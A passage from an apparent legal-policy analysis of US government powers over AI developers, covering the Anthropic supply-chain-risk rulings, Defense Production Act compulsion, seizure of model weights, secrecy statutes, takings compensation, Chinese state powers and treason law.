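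In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the government on the merits. An earlier analysis in the National Law Review gives the fullest account of the ruling. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Katsas held that this amounts to "manipulating" the product in the ordinary sense of the word, and that section 4713 covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons. He therefore called manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk, while accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions".

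Section 4713 also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic argued that the department could have ended its contracts without labelling the company a threat. The majority answered that ending them for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

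The majority also rejected the constitutional claims, holding that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. This is the least convincing part of the decision. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and expected Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. An orderly wartime replacement may well take that long, but it is hard to see why the department couldn't have spared a week or two to hear the company's reply first.

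Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list should take its meaning from the specific items before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would limit it to subversive or deceptive acts. She reasoned that a broader reading would make the statute's references to hostile conduct almost redundant. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a contractual restriction the government dislikes, even if the restriction is lawful and applied in good faith.

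The text partly supports both sides. In Katsas's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and "extract data", which is also on the list, does not obviously require malice. But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

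The bigger difficulty with the majority's reading is its breadth. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under that reading every one of them would certainly "manipulate" its product. The National Law Review's analysis adds that an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and that a company that can send out software updates could "manipulate" its own application. If nearly every supplier meets the definition, the only remaining limits are the secretary's findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would suffice, and the majority reviewed those findings generously.

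How the ruling applies to restrictions that exist only in a contract is also uncertain. The majority relied on Claude's training, but Anthropic's usage policy for the military was only a contract term, and Claude's training may only partly match it. A developer that wrote its conditions into the contract and trained no refusals into the model could argue that it had not manipulated anything. Henderson's warning suggests she doubts this argument would protect anyone.

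### How far the rulings conflict

The two decisions are compatible on the definition of a supply chain risk. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that section 4713, unlike section 3252, does not require a bad motive.

The free speech rulings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion. It reasoned that the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits on military AI. Lin had also considered the continued negotiations but drew the opposite conclusion. She thought the government was willing to make a quiet deal once it had punished the company publicly.

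Lin was judging the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, both announced in angry posts, as well as a formal designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower procurement decision. An official can have a sound contractual reason for dropping a supplier and still go much further out of spite, which would explain part of the difference between the rulings. But Lin found the formal designation retaliatory too, and Hegseth made both formal determinations on the same day over the same dispute.

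### The case for each side

The government's best argument is that an army can't depend on its supplier's permission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that an AI supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. The telephone call that Michael described shows the problem. If an operation comes close to one of the restrictions, a commander may have minutes to decide, and the person on the other end of the line is an unelected executive.

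The vagueness of the restrictions strengthens this argument. "Mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary, so a contract that forbids it gives the company grounds to dispute the government's interpretation. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the restrictions would have barely constrained the military, and the dispute was mostly about who decides whether they cover a doubtful case.

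Anthropic had no way to watch or stop the department's use of Claude, so "veto" is a poor description of its power. If the department had breached the conditions, Anthropic could only have complained or sued afterwards, and only if it found out. A commander has more reason to worry about refusals trained into the model, though testing before installation should reveal many of them.

Michael also overstated the restrictions. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState, which is sympathetic to the government, reports that Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter commercial terms, which were not the ones in dispute.

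Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier should not be punished for restrictions it disclosed. The department agreed to the restrictions and worked under them. When it changed its mind, Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. A buyer with other suppliers can walk away. If it can also shut the supplier out of other companies' defence work, suppliers aren't really free to refuse its terms, and they have a reason to keep quiet about their products' limits. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies made a similar point to Lin, warning that the government's actions would discourage the people who know the technology best from discussing how it could go wrong.

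This argument is strongest where the department buys directly from the developer and weaker where the developer is a subcontractor. If a contractor builds Claude into targeting software, Anthropic's restrictions could reach the military through that software even if the department cancelled its own contract with Anthropic. The government raised this problem in court, but Michael's memorandum did not mention it, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with it. The department could, for instance, require its contractors to deliver software free of such restrictions, which would protect commanders without declaring the developer a danger to national security.

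### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court ("en banc"). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also objects in the petition that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

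Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and secretary of defense, supported the petition. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians also supported it. A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it in November, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI.

The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question for the full court (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept, because lawyers are already warning software companies that ordinary features of their products could now count as supply chain risks. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured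 the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November, and no news of a decision on the petition had appeared by early December.

### What the penalty is

Anthropic's penalty is exclusion from contracts. Neither statute makes it a crime to refuse a contract term, and neither court was considering a criminal charge. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" in his February post, but only if the company failed to help during the phase-out. Anthropic has kept its weights, its staff and its commercial business, and in November it listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

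The exclusion under section 4713 keeps Claude out of the department's systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. The contract clause forbids them to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". This clearly covers Claude inside a weapon's software, but nobody is sure whether it covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and also handles the contractor's defence invoices. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products from the whole company to be safe. Many have also had to certify that they don't use them, and knowingly giving the government a false certificate can itself create legal liability.

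The Justice Department described narrower limits in the California case. It told the court that the designation would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website). These statements concerned section 3252, so a contractor can't safely assume that they also apply to the exclusion that remains in force.

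The financial damage is hard to estimate. Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic's forecast covered the wider measures that Lin has since blocked. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the designation. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic much, since the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. Lin attributed the company's continued health to her March preliminary injunction, which had suspended the measures she was reviewing.

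The exclusion has not ended the government's interest in Anthropic's models. In April, while the department was removing Claude, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use it. Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Michael has called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software flaws. His distinction is reasonable up to a point, since a restriction on autonomous weapons matters little to someone looking for network vulnerabilities. But it also suggests that the department objected to Anthropic's conditions rather than to any risk in its technology.

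Disclosure may not be enough to protect the open company. A signed acknowledgement of the model's trained-in refusals is a good answer to a charge of sabotage, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling the refusals can still count as manipulation. The concealed team would be in a worse position if it delivered a model with refusals it had not revealed, because that is deceptive manipulation even on Henderson's narrower reading. Exclusion would hardly affect the independent group, which has no government contracts to lose. An agency that wanted the group's model without conditions would need a different power.

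## Compulsion: what a government can order or take

An agency that can't get a system on terms it likes may use legal power to compel the developer to supply, change, keep secret or give up the system. No single American statute lets it do all of this. The government's legal position is strong when it wants to buy what a developer already sells, weaker when it wants the developer to make something new, and weakest when it wants the developer's secrets or whole business.

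### Priority for the existing product

The most useful power comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title I lets the president order that a defence contract "shall take priority" over a company's other work. In practice, an agency puts a rating on its purchase order, and the company must fill that order before unrated ones. It can't charge the government more than for a comparable unrated order.

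For an AI developer, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains, a rated order would move the government to the front of the queue for the model that everyone else gets. Agencies already use ratings for software and computing services, and he considers this power well established. It would matter most when chips are scarce, because the developer might have to slow down or turn away other customers. (A later section deals with the act's protection for companies that obey such orders.)

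Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the more serious threat is prison for its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Recent administrations have mostly used the act to spend money or bring companies together. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has paid for power lines, coal plants and part of a gas pipeline. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026 Trump invoked a section on voluntary agreements so that munitions makers could discuss shortages with the government.

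The act's compulsory powers are also temporary. Trump signed the latest stopgap funding law on 2 September 2026. The August text of that law's extensions, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Congress has renewed the act more than 50 times but let the powers lapse in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). If they lapse again, the government would have to rely on its ordinary bargaining power or find another statute.

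### Removing the restrictions

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic to get Claude without the usage restrictions in the company's contract. That goes further than demanding priority for government orders, and it is unclear whether the act allows it.

Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on how a court would describe the demand. The government could argue that it wants the same product on different terms, since the weights would not change. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. The Commerce Department's regulations help Anthropic, because they let a company reject a rated order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". But they also let the department direct otherwise, so officials in the same administration could remove that protection.

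The government could also use the act's allocation power, which lets the president divide up materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favours the government. He also cites Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the act applies to AI and observed that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

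Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. That history suggests a weakness in the government's case, because allocation is a way to divide something scarce. Computing time is scarce, so the government could plausibly claim a share of a developer's data centre. But a contractual ban on mass surveillance doesn't create a shortage, so removing it would not free up any chips for the army.

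The government would also have had to explain how a product could be so essential that it had to compel the supplier, yet also be a supply chain risk. Both claims can be true, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But a judge would probably have asked why the department was demanding more of a product it planned to remove.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Congress meant the act for mobilising industry in emergencies (*Warren and Kim, in Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*). Their statement has little weight in court, but Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles the act's renewal.

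Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead, so no court has ruled on his theory. Rozenshtein expected that a company given a formal order would obey under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and seek an emergency court order within days. He also pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone made Anthropic give way. Anthropic did not give way, which is mild evidence that a threat with doubtful legal backing works poorly on a company that can afford to fight.

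Congress could make the act clearer, but the proposed changes would do little for a company in Anthropic's position. The *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed by Representative Warren Davidson in June 2026, would limit some of the president's powers to declared emergencies (Davidson, 2026). That limit would apply only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, not when it places an order with one company. A smaller change, striking the words "or appropriate", would help more. The president would then have to consider an order necessary, which is harder to claim when several other developers offer similar models. The amendment would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

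### Building a new version

If the model itself refuses a task, the government would have to make the developer retrain it, not just remove a contract term, and the legal case for ordering retraining is weaker.

The act lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. Some agencies have read this as covering products that a company does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The regulations partly support his view, since by default a company may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply.

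The government's best textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology, which could cover retraining. But the Supreme Court has become wary of broad claims of power based on vague wording. Rozenshtein cites its decision against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs and thinks the same approach would count against the more ambitious uses of the act.

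He compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it sought. The Defense Production Act is a stronger basis because Congress wrote it to direct industry. Even so, making a factory produce something it has deliberately avoided goes much further than making it produce more of what it already makes.

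Forced retraining also raises a First Amendment objection. If a developer's choices about what its model will say are editorial choices, an order to reverse them makes the company express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection goes.

The objection is weaker for a version that only the military would use, because nobody would mistake the answers of a model on a classified network for Anthropic's public opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the government could require law schools to give military recruiters equal access, partly because hosting a recruiter does not mean endorsing him. An order to build a military model goes further than requiring access, since the company's engineers would have to create the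 new behaviour. Even so, a developer would have a much stronger speech claim if the government tried to change the model the company sells to the public.

An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can specify the model's behaviour as precisely as the government can specify a ventilator or a shell. If officials rejected a clumsy result, the developer might truthfully reply that it had done what they asked, and a court would struggle to tell whether the developer had been unlucky or had quietly resisted.

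### Handing over the weights

A developer that sells access to a hosted model usually doesn't sell the model's weights. An order for the weights is therefore open to the same objection as an order for a new product, even though the weights already exist. The original Defense Production Act contained a separate power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government can use a patented invention or copy a copyrighted work without permission, and the owner can only sue for compensation. This helps an agency that already has a copy of the weights, but it doesn't oblige a developer to hand over weights it has kept secret.

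Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president gather information by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect a company's records, premises and property. The Biden administration used this power in a 2023 executive order that made developers report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. Trump has since revoked the order, but the statute remains the best existing tool for finding out what a company has built. Examining a model on the company's own computers counts as gathering information, but the power probably doesn't extend to taking a copy and using it, because that is taking property.

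If copies of a model already run on partner companies' classified platforms, the government could order a partner, rather than the developer, to hand over the model. The partner's contract with the developer might forbid it to comply, and a court would then have to decide whether the order or the contract prevailed. A developer that wants to resist compulsion therefore has reason to care who hosts its model and on what terms.

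The independent group has less protection if it holds a stolen copy. Investigators with a warrant can seize the copy as evidence or stolen property, and the group could not claim payment for something it never owned. The concealed project's team is in a similar position, because the right to object would usually belong to the company. In both cases, the government's main difficulty is finding out that the model exists.

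### Keeping it secret

A government might accept that a developer owns a dangerous model but still want to stop the developer from publishing the weights or describing how they work. The US government usually can't do this by classifying them, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A military version built under contract may be covered, but the commercial model it came from usually isn't.

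The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 reaches private work. When an agency head believes that publishing an invention "might" be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who obeys can claim compensation for damage the order causes. One who knowingly breaks it can go to prison for two years and may forfeit any claim to compensation. But the process begins with a patent application, and developers protect weights as trade secrets, so a developer that doesn't apply for a patent isn't exposed to this kind of order.

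Nuclear law has no such gap. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as "all data" about the design of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

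The government tested the rule against the press in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish his article. Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He acknowledged that American courts rarely block publication in advance, but reasoned that a mistake in this case could contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed. In September 1979, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The magazine printed the article that November.

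The case therefore supports the government less than it seems to. One trial judge accepted a ban because of a specific statute and an extreme danger, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning. The case also shows how secrecy fails when several people can work out the same thing independently, which is a serious problem for AI because researchers have published many of the main methods.

Congress has passed no equivalent rule for AI models. The nuclear statute might apply to a model that could produce a working weapon design. If the weights contain that knowledge, even if the model derived it by combining public facts during training, the government could argue that they contain restricted data. That argument would be novel and would cover only a small part of what makes a frontier model valuable. The statute does not cover a model that breaks into networks.

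A new law that made some models secret from the moment they were created would face First Amendment challenges. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. It is less clear that weights are protected, since people can't read them and mostly use them to run a machine. A ban on releasing the weights of a proven cyberweapon would therefore be much easier to defend than a ban on discussing how it was trained.

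### Giving up the company

In April 1952, with a strike threatening weapons production for the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, though no statute authorised it. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and the majority found that neither authorised the seizure.

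Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Seizing an AI developer today would probably fall into the weakest category, because Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property for defence and then let it expire. Declaring AI vital to national security would not change this, since the Court rejected the 1952 steel seizure even though steel was vital then.

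Some narrower seizure laws remain in force. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the military draft law, the president can order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take "immediate possession" of a plant whose owner refuses. Software on a rented server fits those words poorly. The law also covers only goods that Congress has authorised "exclusively for the use of the armed forces", which rules out a general-purpose chatbot. A model made specifically for the military and stored on a physical disk would fit better, and a government determined to seize a developer's data centre would probably argue that the law covers such a model.

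Emergency economic powers are better suited to stopping a transfer than to taking over a company. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. A president could use the law to freeze a sale of model weights to a foreign buyer, and he might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders give him power over the developer too.

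Freezing property does not transfer ownership to the government. The act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners or foreign countries that took part or helped. The war with Iran might satisfy the first condition, but an American developer would not satisfy the second.

Congress could supply the missing authority. In 1916 it gave the president power to take over the railways in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it the following year. The government ran the railways until it returned them to their owners in 1920. A similar law for AI developers would largely remove the *Youngstown* objection, but the government would still have to pay compensation.

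### What the state would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause, and that disclosing them can be a taking because a secret loses its value once competitors know it.

Courts usually award the property's market value at the time of the taking. They base this on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and exclude any value created by the government's urgent demand. A temporary takeover can still be expensive. After the army took over a laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the government had to pay the owner for the lost value of its customer relationships as well as for the use of the building.

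Suppose the government takes something from a developer worth $380 billion, the value Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) gave for Anthropic in February. Assume also that the developer sells the military $2 billion of services a year, half of it profit, and that its current model stays useful for three years. The other assumptions are in the table, and the calculation ignores interest.

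| What the government takes | Assumed loss to the owner | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights, kept secret and used only by the military | All profit on military sales for three years: $1 billion × 3 | $3 billion |
| A copy of the weights, which it also gives to competitors | 30 per cent of the company's value | $114 billion |
| The whole company | The company's full value | $380 billion |

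The government would receive the same weights in the first two cases, but its bill would be 38 times higher in the second, so how it uses a copy can affect the bill more than taking the copy does. The 30 per cent figure is a guess, and lawyers for the two sides would dispute it for years. The bill would also depend on the date of the taking. At Anthropic's November valuation of almost $2 trillion, taking the whole company would cost more than the record $1.5 trillion that the administration wants for a year of defence.

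The duty to pay compensation does not always deter the government from taking a company. If a statute authorises the taking, the owner generally can't stop it and has to sue for payment afterwards. The president who ordered it may have left office by the time payment is due, and a standing federal fund pays most court judgments against the government without a new vote in Congress.

### Control in small steps

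The price is one reason to doubt that the United States will nationalise its AI developers outright. Some AI governance researchers expect "soft nationalization" instead, in which the government gains control through many smaller measures and takes full ownership only as a last resort. The government might first require companies to report to it, then station officials inside them, approve their customers or large training runs, ration their chips, and eventually ask for seats on their boards. The researchers argue that such measures can meet most national security needs while preserving the competition between developers that made American AI strong.

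Events in 2026 broadly fit this prediction. The administration has gained testing access, written rules against suppliers' off-switches and discussed buying shares, while Trump has said that he won't nationalise the leading developers. Small measures are also easier to defend in court, because a reporting duty usually requires no compensation and a company that signs a contract can hardly claim that the government took its property.

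One weakness of the idea is that almost any regulation can count as a step towards nationalisation. Banks report to regulators, admit examiners and need permission for mergers, but most remain private. A better test of full command is who can decide to train a model, release it or shut it down, regardless of who owns the shares. By that test, the American developers remained private in 2026, although the government could restrict their customers and shut them out of its own market.

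Government intervention can escalate quickly, as it did in the financial crisis of 2008. When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private mortgage companies with public duties, were failing, their regulator took control of them under a law that Congress had passed only weeks earlier. The Treasury also obtained the right to buy almost 80 per cent of their shares. A frontier developer that had borrowed heavily for data centres might accept similar terms in a crisis, and its consent would remove most of the legal obstacles that protect a healthy company.

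### Staff who can leave

A government that acquires the company may still lose the people who make it valuable. A former technical employee of a frontier developer, writing as jhallard, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that there is no reliable recipe for a leading model. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of a few researchers who can easily find other work. Many are already rich, and some chose their employer for its mission. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor.

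The essay imagines the government forcing Anthropic to hand over an existing model, then its latest one, and finally a version that does not refuse requests. In this scenario, each model is worth less than officials expect because models start to fall behind within months. Employees stop working late, and a few senior safety researchers resign. Investors and customers begin to worry about political interference. The government has to rescue the company and ends up controlling a business that no longer leads the field.

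This scenario is invented and assumes that almost everything goes wrong. Some researchers would stay out of patriotism, or because only the government could offer them enough chips. Others might leave for a competitor that already works willingly with the military, which would hurt Anthropic more than it hurt the government. Still, the law supports the central point that the government can order a company to perform but can't order a particular engineer to keep working there. Title I of the Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude.

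The objection matters much less if the government wants only what the model can already do than if it wants to build the next model. A model that can break into most networks would remain useful for months even if all its makers resigned. jhallard also observes that better models speed up the software work behind their successors. As models take over more of that work, a state that holds the weights and the computers will depend less on reluctant staff.

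### China's wider powers

Chinese law gives the state more ways to demand a company's help. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with law. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. Another law lets the state requisition civilian property, including equipment and facilities, once it has declared a defence mobilisation.

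These powers have limits on paper. The words "in accordance with law" leave the scope of Article 7 unclear, though foreign officials sometimes read it as a duty to do whatever an intelligence officer asks. The same statute requires agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations, and China's constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property.

The larger difference is what a company can do when it thinks officials have gone too far. Anthropic sued the Department of Defense and won in one of two courts. China's law on suits against the government excludes state acts in national defence and foreign affairs, and its courts answer to the Communist Party. A developer there would have little hope of stopping a requisition in court, and its managers would know this when an official made an informal request.

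The Chinese state can often get what it wants from a company without issuing an order. The Communist Party has branches inside many private companies, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in some technology firms. One such investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained a board seat. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel works in a similar way, but U.S. Steel can go to an independent court if it thinks the government has exceeded its rights.

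China also has more power over staff who want to leave. Its exit law lets the authorities stop citizens who might endanger national security from going abroad. A Chinese researcher who resigns in protest may therefore be unable to join a foreign competitor.

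## Treason, insurrection and seditious conspiracy

Treason can be punished by death, while the penalties for disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act are mild by comparison. But American law confines treason to making war on the United States or helping a foreign enemy. A company does neither by building a dangerous model, keeping it from the government or refusing to sell it.

Treason is the only crime that the Constitution defines. Under Article III, section 3, it consists only of "levying War" against the United States or of "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". The framers deliberately kept the definition narrow. Repressive governments had long used treason trials to silence legitimate opposition, and Crane and Pearlstein's *Treason Clause* explains that the framers wanted to prevent the same abuse in the United States.

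Section 2381 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, applies this definition to anyone who owes allegiance to the United States. The penalty is death, or at least five years in prison and a fine of at least $10,000. A convicted traitor can never hold federal office.

### Allegiance

Citizens owe allegiance wherever they live. In *Kawakita v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the treason conviction of Tomoya Kawakita, who was American by birth and Japanese by parentage. He spent the war in Japan as an interpreter for a private nickel company that supplied the Japanese government, and he beat and kicked American prisoners to make them work harder. He argued that while he lived in Japan he owed loyalty only to Japan. The Court replied that he could have renounced his American citizenship, but could not keep it for its benefits while helping the enemy.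 It accepted that a dual national may raise coercion as a defence.

An American researcher who moves abroad to build models for a wartime enemy therefore remains exposed to a treason charge, even if a private company pays the salary. The Supreme Court held in *Carlisle v. United States* (1873) that foreigners owe the United States temporary allegiance while they live there, so the rule also reaches foreign staff at American developers. Someone abroad without American nationality can't commit treason against the United States, whatever he does with stolen weights.

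### Aid and comfort to an enemy

Helping an enemy is treason only if the accused gives real help and intends to betray the country by doing so. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cramer v. United States* (1945) on the lack of real help. In June 1942 Anthony Cramer, a German-born American, met his old friend Werner Thiel, one of a group of saboteurs who had just landed from German submarines. They drank and talked in public places, and another saboteur joined them briefly. Cramer suspected that Thiel had come by submarine, and he agreed to look after Thiel's money, but the government did not claim that he had known the saboteurs were coming.

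A jury convicted Cramer, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The prosecution relied mainly on the meetings, but its witnesses established only that the men had met and talked. The testimony did not show that Cramer had given the saboteurs information, shelter or supplies, or even paid for their drinks.

By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a treason conviction in *Haupt v. United States* (1947). Hans Haupt, the father of another of the saboteurs, sheltered his son for six days, helped him buy a car and went with him to get back his son's job at a factory that made parts for bomb sights. Each act was ordinary, but each helped the son carry out his mission. The trial judge had told the jury to acquit if Haupt meant only to help his son "as an individual". The jury also heard that Haupt had said he would kill his son before sending him to fight Germany. It convicted him, and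 he received a life sentence.

Ordinary commercial services can therefore be aid and comfort. A developer that knowingly uses its model to help a saboteur find weak points in the power grid for an enemy army is in much the same position as Haupt was with the car. If it sells the same access without knowing who the customer is, it has no intent to betray. A profit motive is not a complete defence. The U.S. Supreme Court cited an 1868 confiscation case in which a partly commercial motive did not rule out aid to the enemy.

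"Enemy" has a narrower meaning in treason law than in politics. Just Security, a website on national security law, notes that the treason statute does not define the word. For guidance, the site looks to the Alien Enemy Act of 1798, which refers to countries against which the United States has "declared war". The United States last declared war in 1942, so by that standard it has had no new enemy since then.

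Prosecutors have used a looser standard at least once. In 2006 they charged Adam Gadahn, an American who appeared in al-Qaeda's propaganda videos, with treason, though Congress had never declared war on al-Qaeda. A drone strike killed him in 2015, before any court could rule on whether a declaration was necessary. The sensible reading is that an enemy is a foreign power or group in open hostilities with the United States, whether or not Congress has declared war. Iran fits that description during the 2026 fighting.

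China does not count as an "enemy" under US treason law in peacetime, however intense the rivalry. Even Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, were charged with conspiracy to commit espionage rather than treason. Someone who secretly sends model weights to a Chinese agency in peacetime would likewise face espionage or export charges.

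An enemy must also be foreign. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Treason Clause* (2025), Americans who rebel may be guilty of levying war, but helping them does not count as aiding "enemies". The Pentagon's technology chief therefore did not change the position of Anthropic or its partners under treason law when he called the company a "hostile party".

The rules of proof also protect defendants, because the prosecution needs two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court. Prosecutors could meet this requirement in Haupt's case because at least two FBI agents had watched the building at all times. An engineer who copies weights to an enemy's server, alone and at night, leaves only computer logs. These don't count as witnesses, and an analyst who reads them the next morning did not see the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court held in Haupt's case that testimony about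 one act is not enough if the jury has to infer the charged act from it. A confession to the FBI can support the witnesses' testimony but can't replace it. Unless two people saw the engineer copy the weights, prosecutors would probably choose a different charge.

### Levying war

An American can commit treason by levying war without any foreign help, but a plot to levy war is not enough. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Bollman & Swartwout* (1807). Erick Bollman and Samuel Swartwout were associates of Aaron Burr, a former vice president who was organising an armed expedition in the west. The government thought Burr meant to seize New Orleans, but the evidence pointed more clearly to an attack on Spanish Mexico.

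Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "to conspire to levy war, and actually to levy war, are distinct offences." Even enlisting soldiers is not levying war; a body of men must assemble to carry out a treasonable purpose by force. The Court found insufficient evidence of this and released both prisoners. But Marshall added that once such a body has assembled, everyone in league with it who performs any part, "however minute, or however remote from the scene of action", is a traitor.

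Levying war doesn't require a battle. According to the summary at the head of *United States v. Burr et al* (Circuit Court, D. Virginia), a body of men levies war if it assembles for war and is in a posture of war, though intent is also required. Justice Samuel Chase had told an earlier jury that a hundred people could commit the crime as well as a thousand, provided that they used some actual force.

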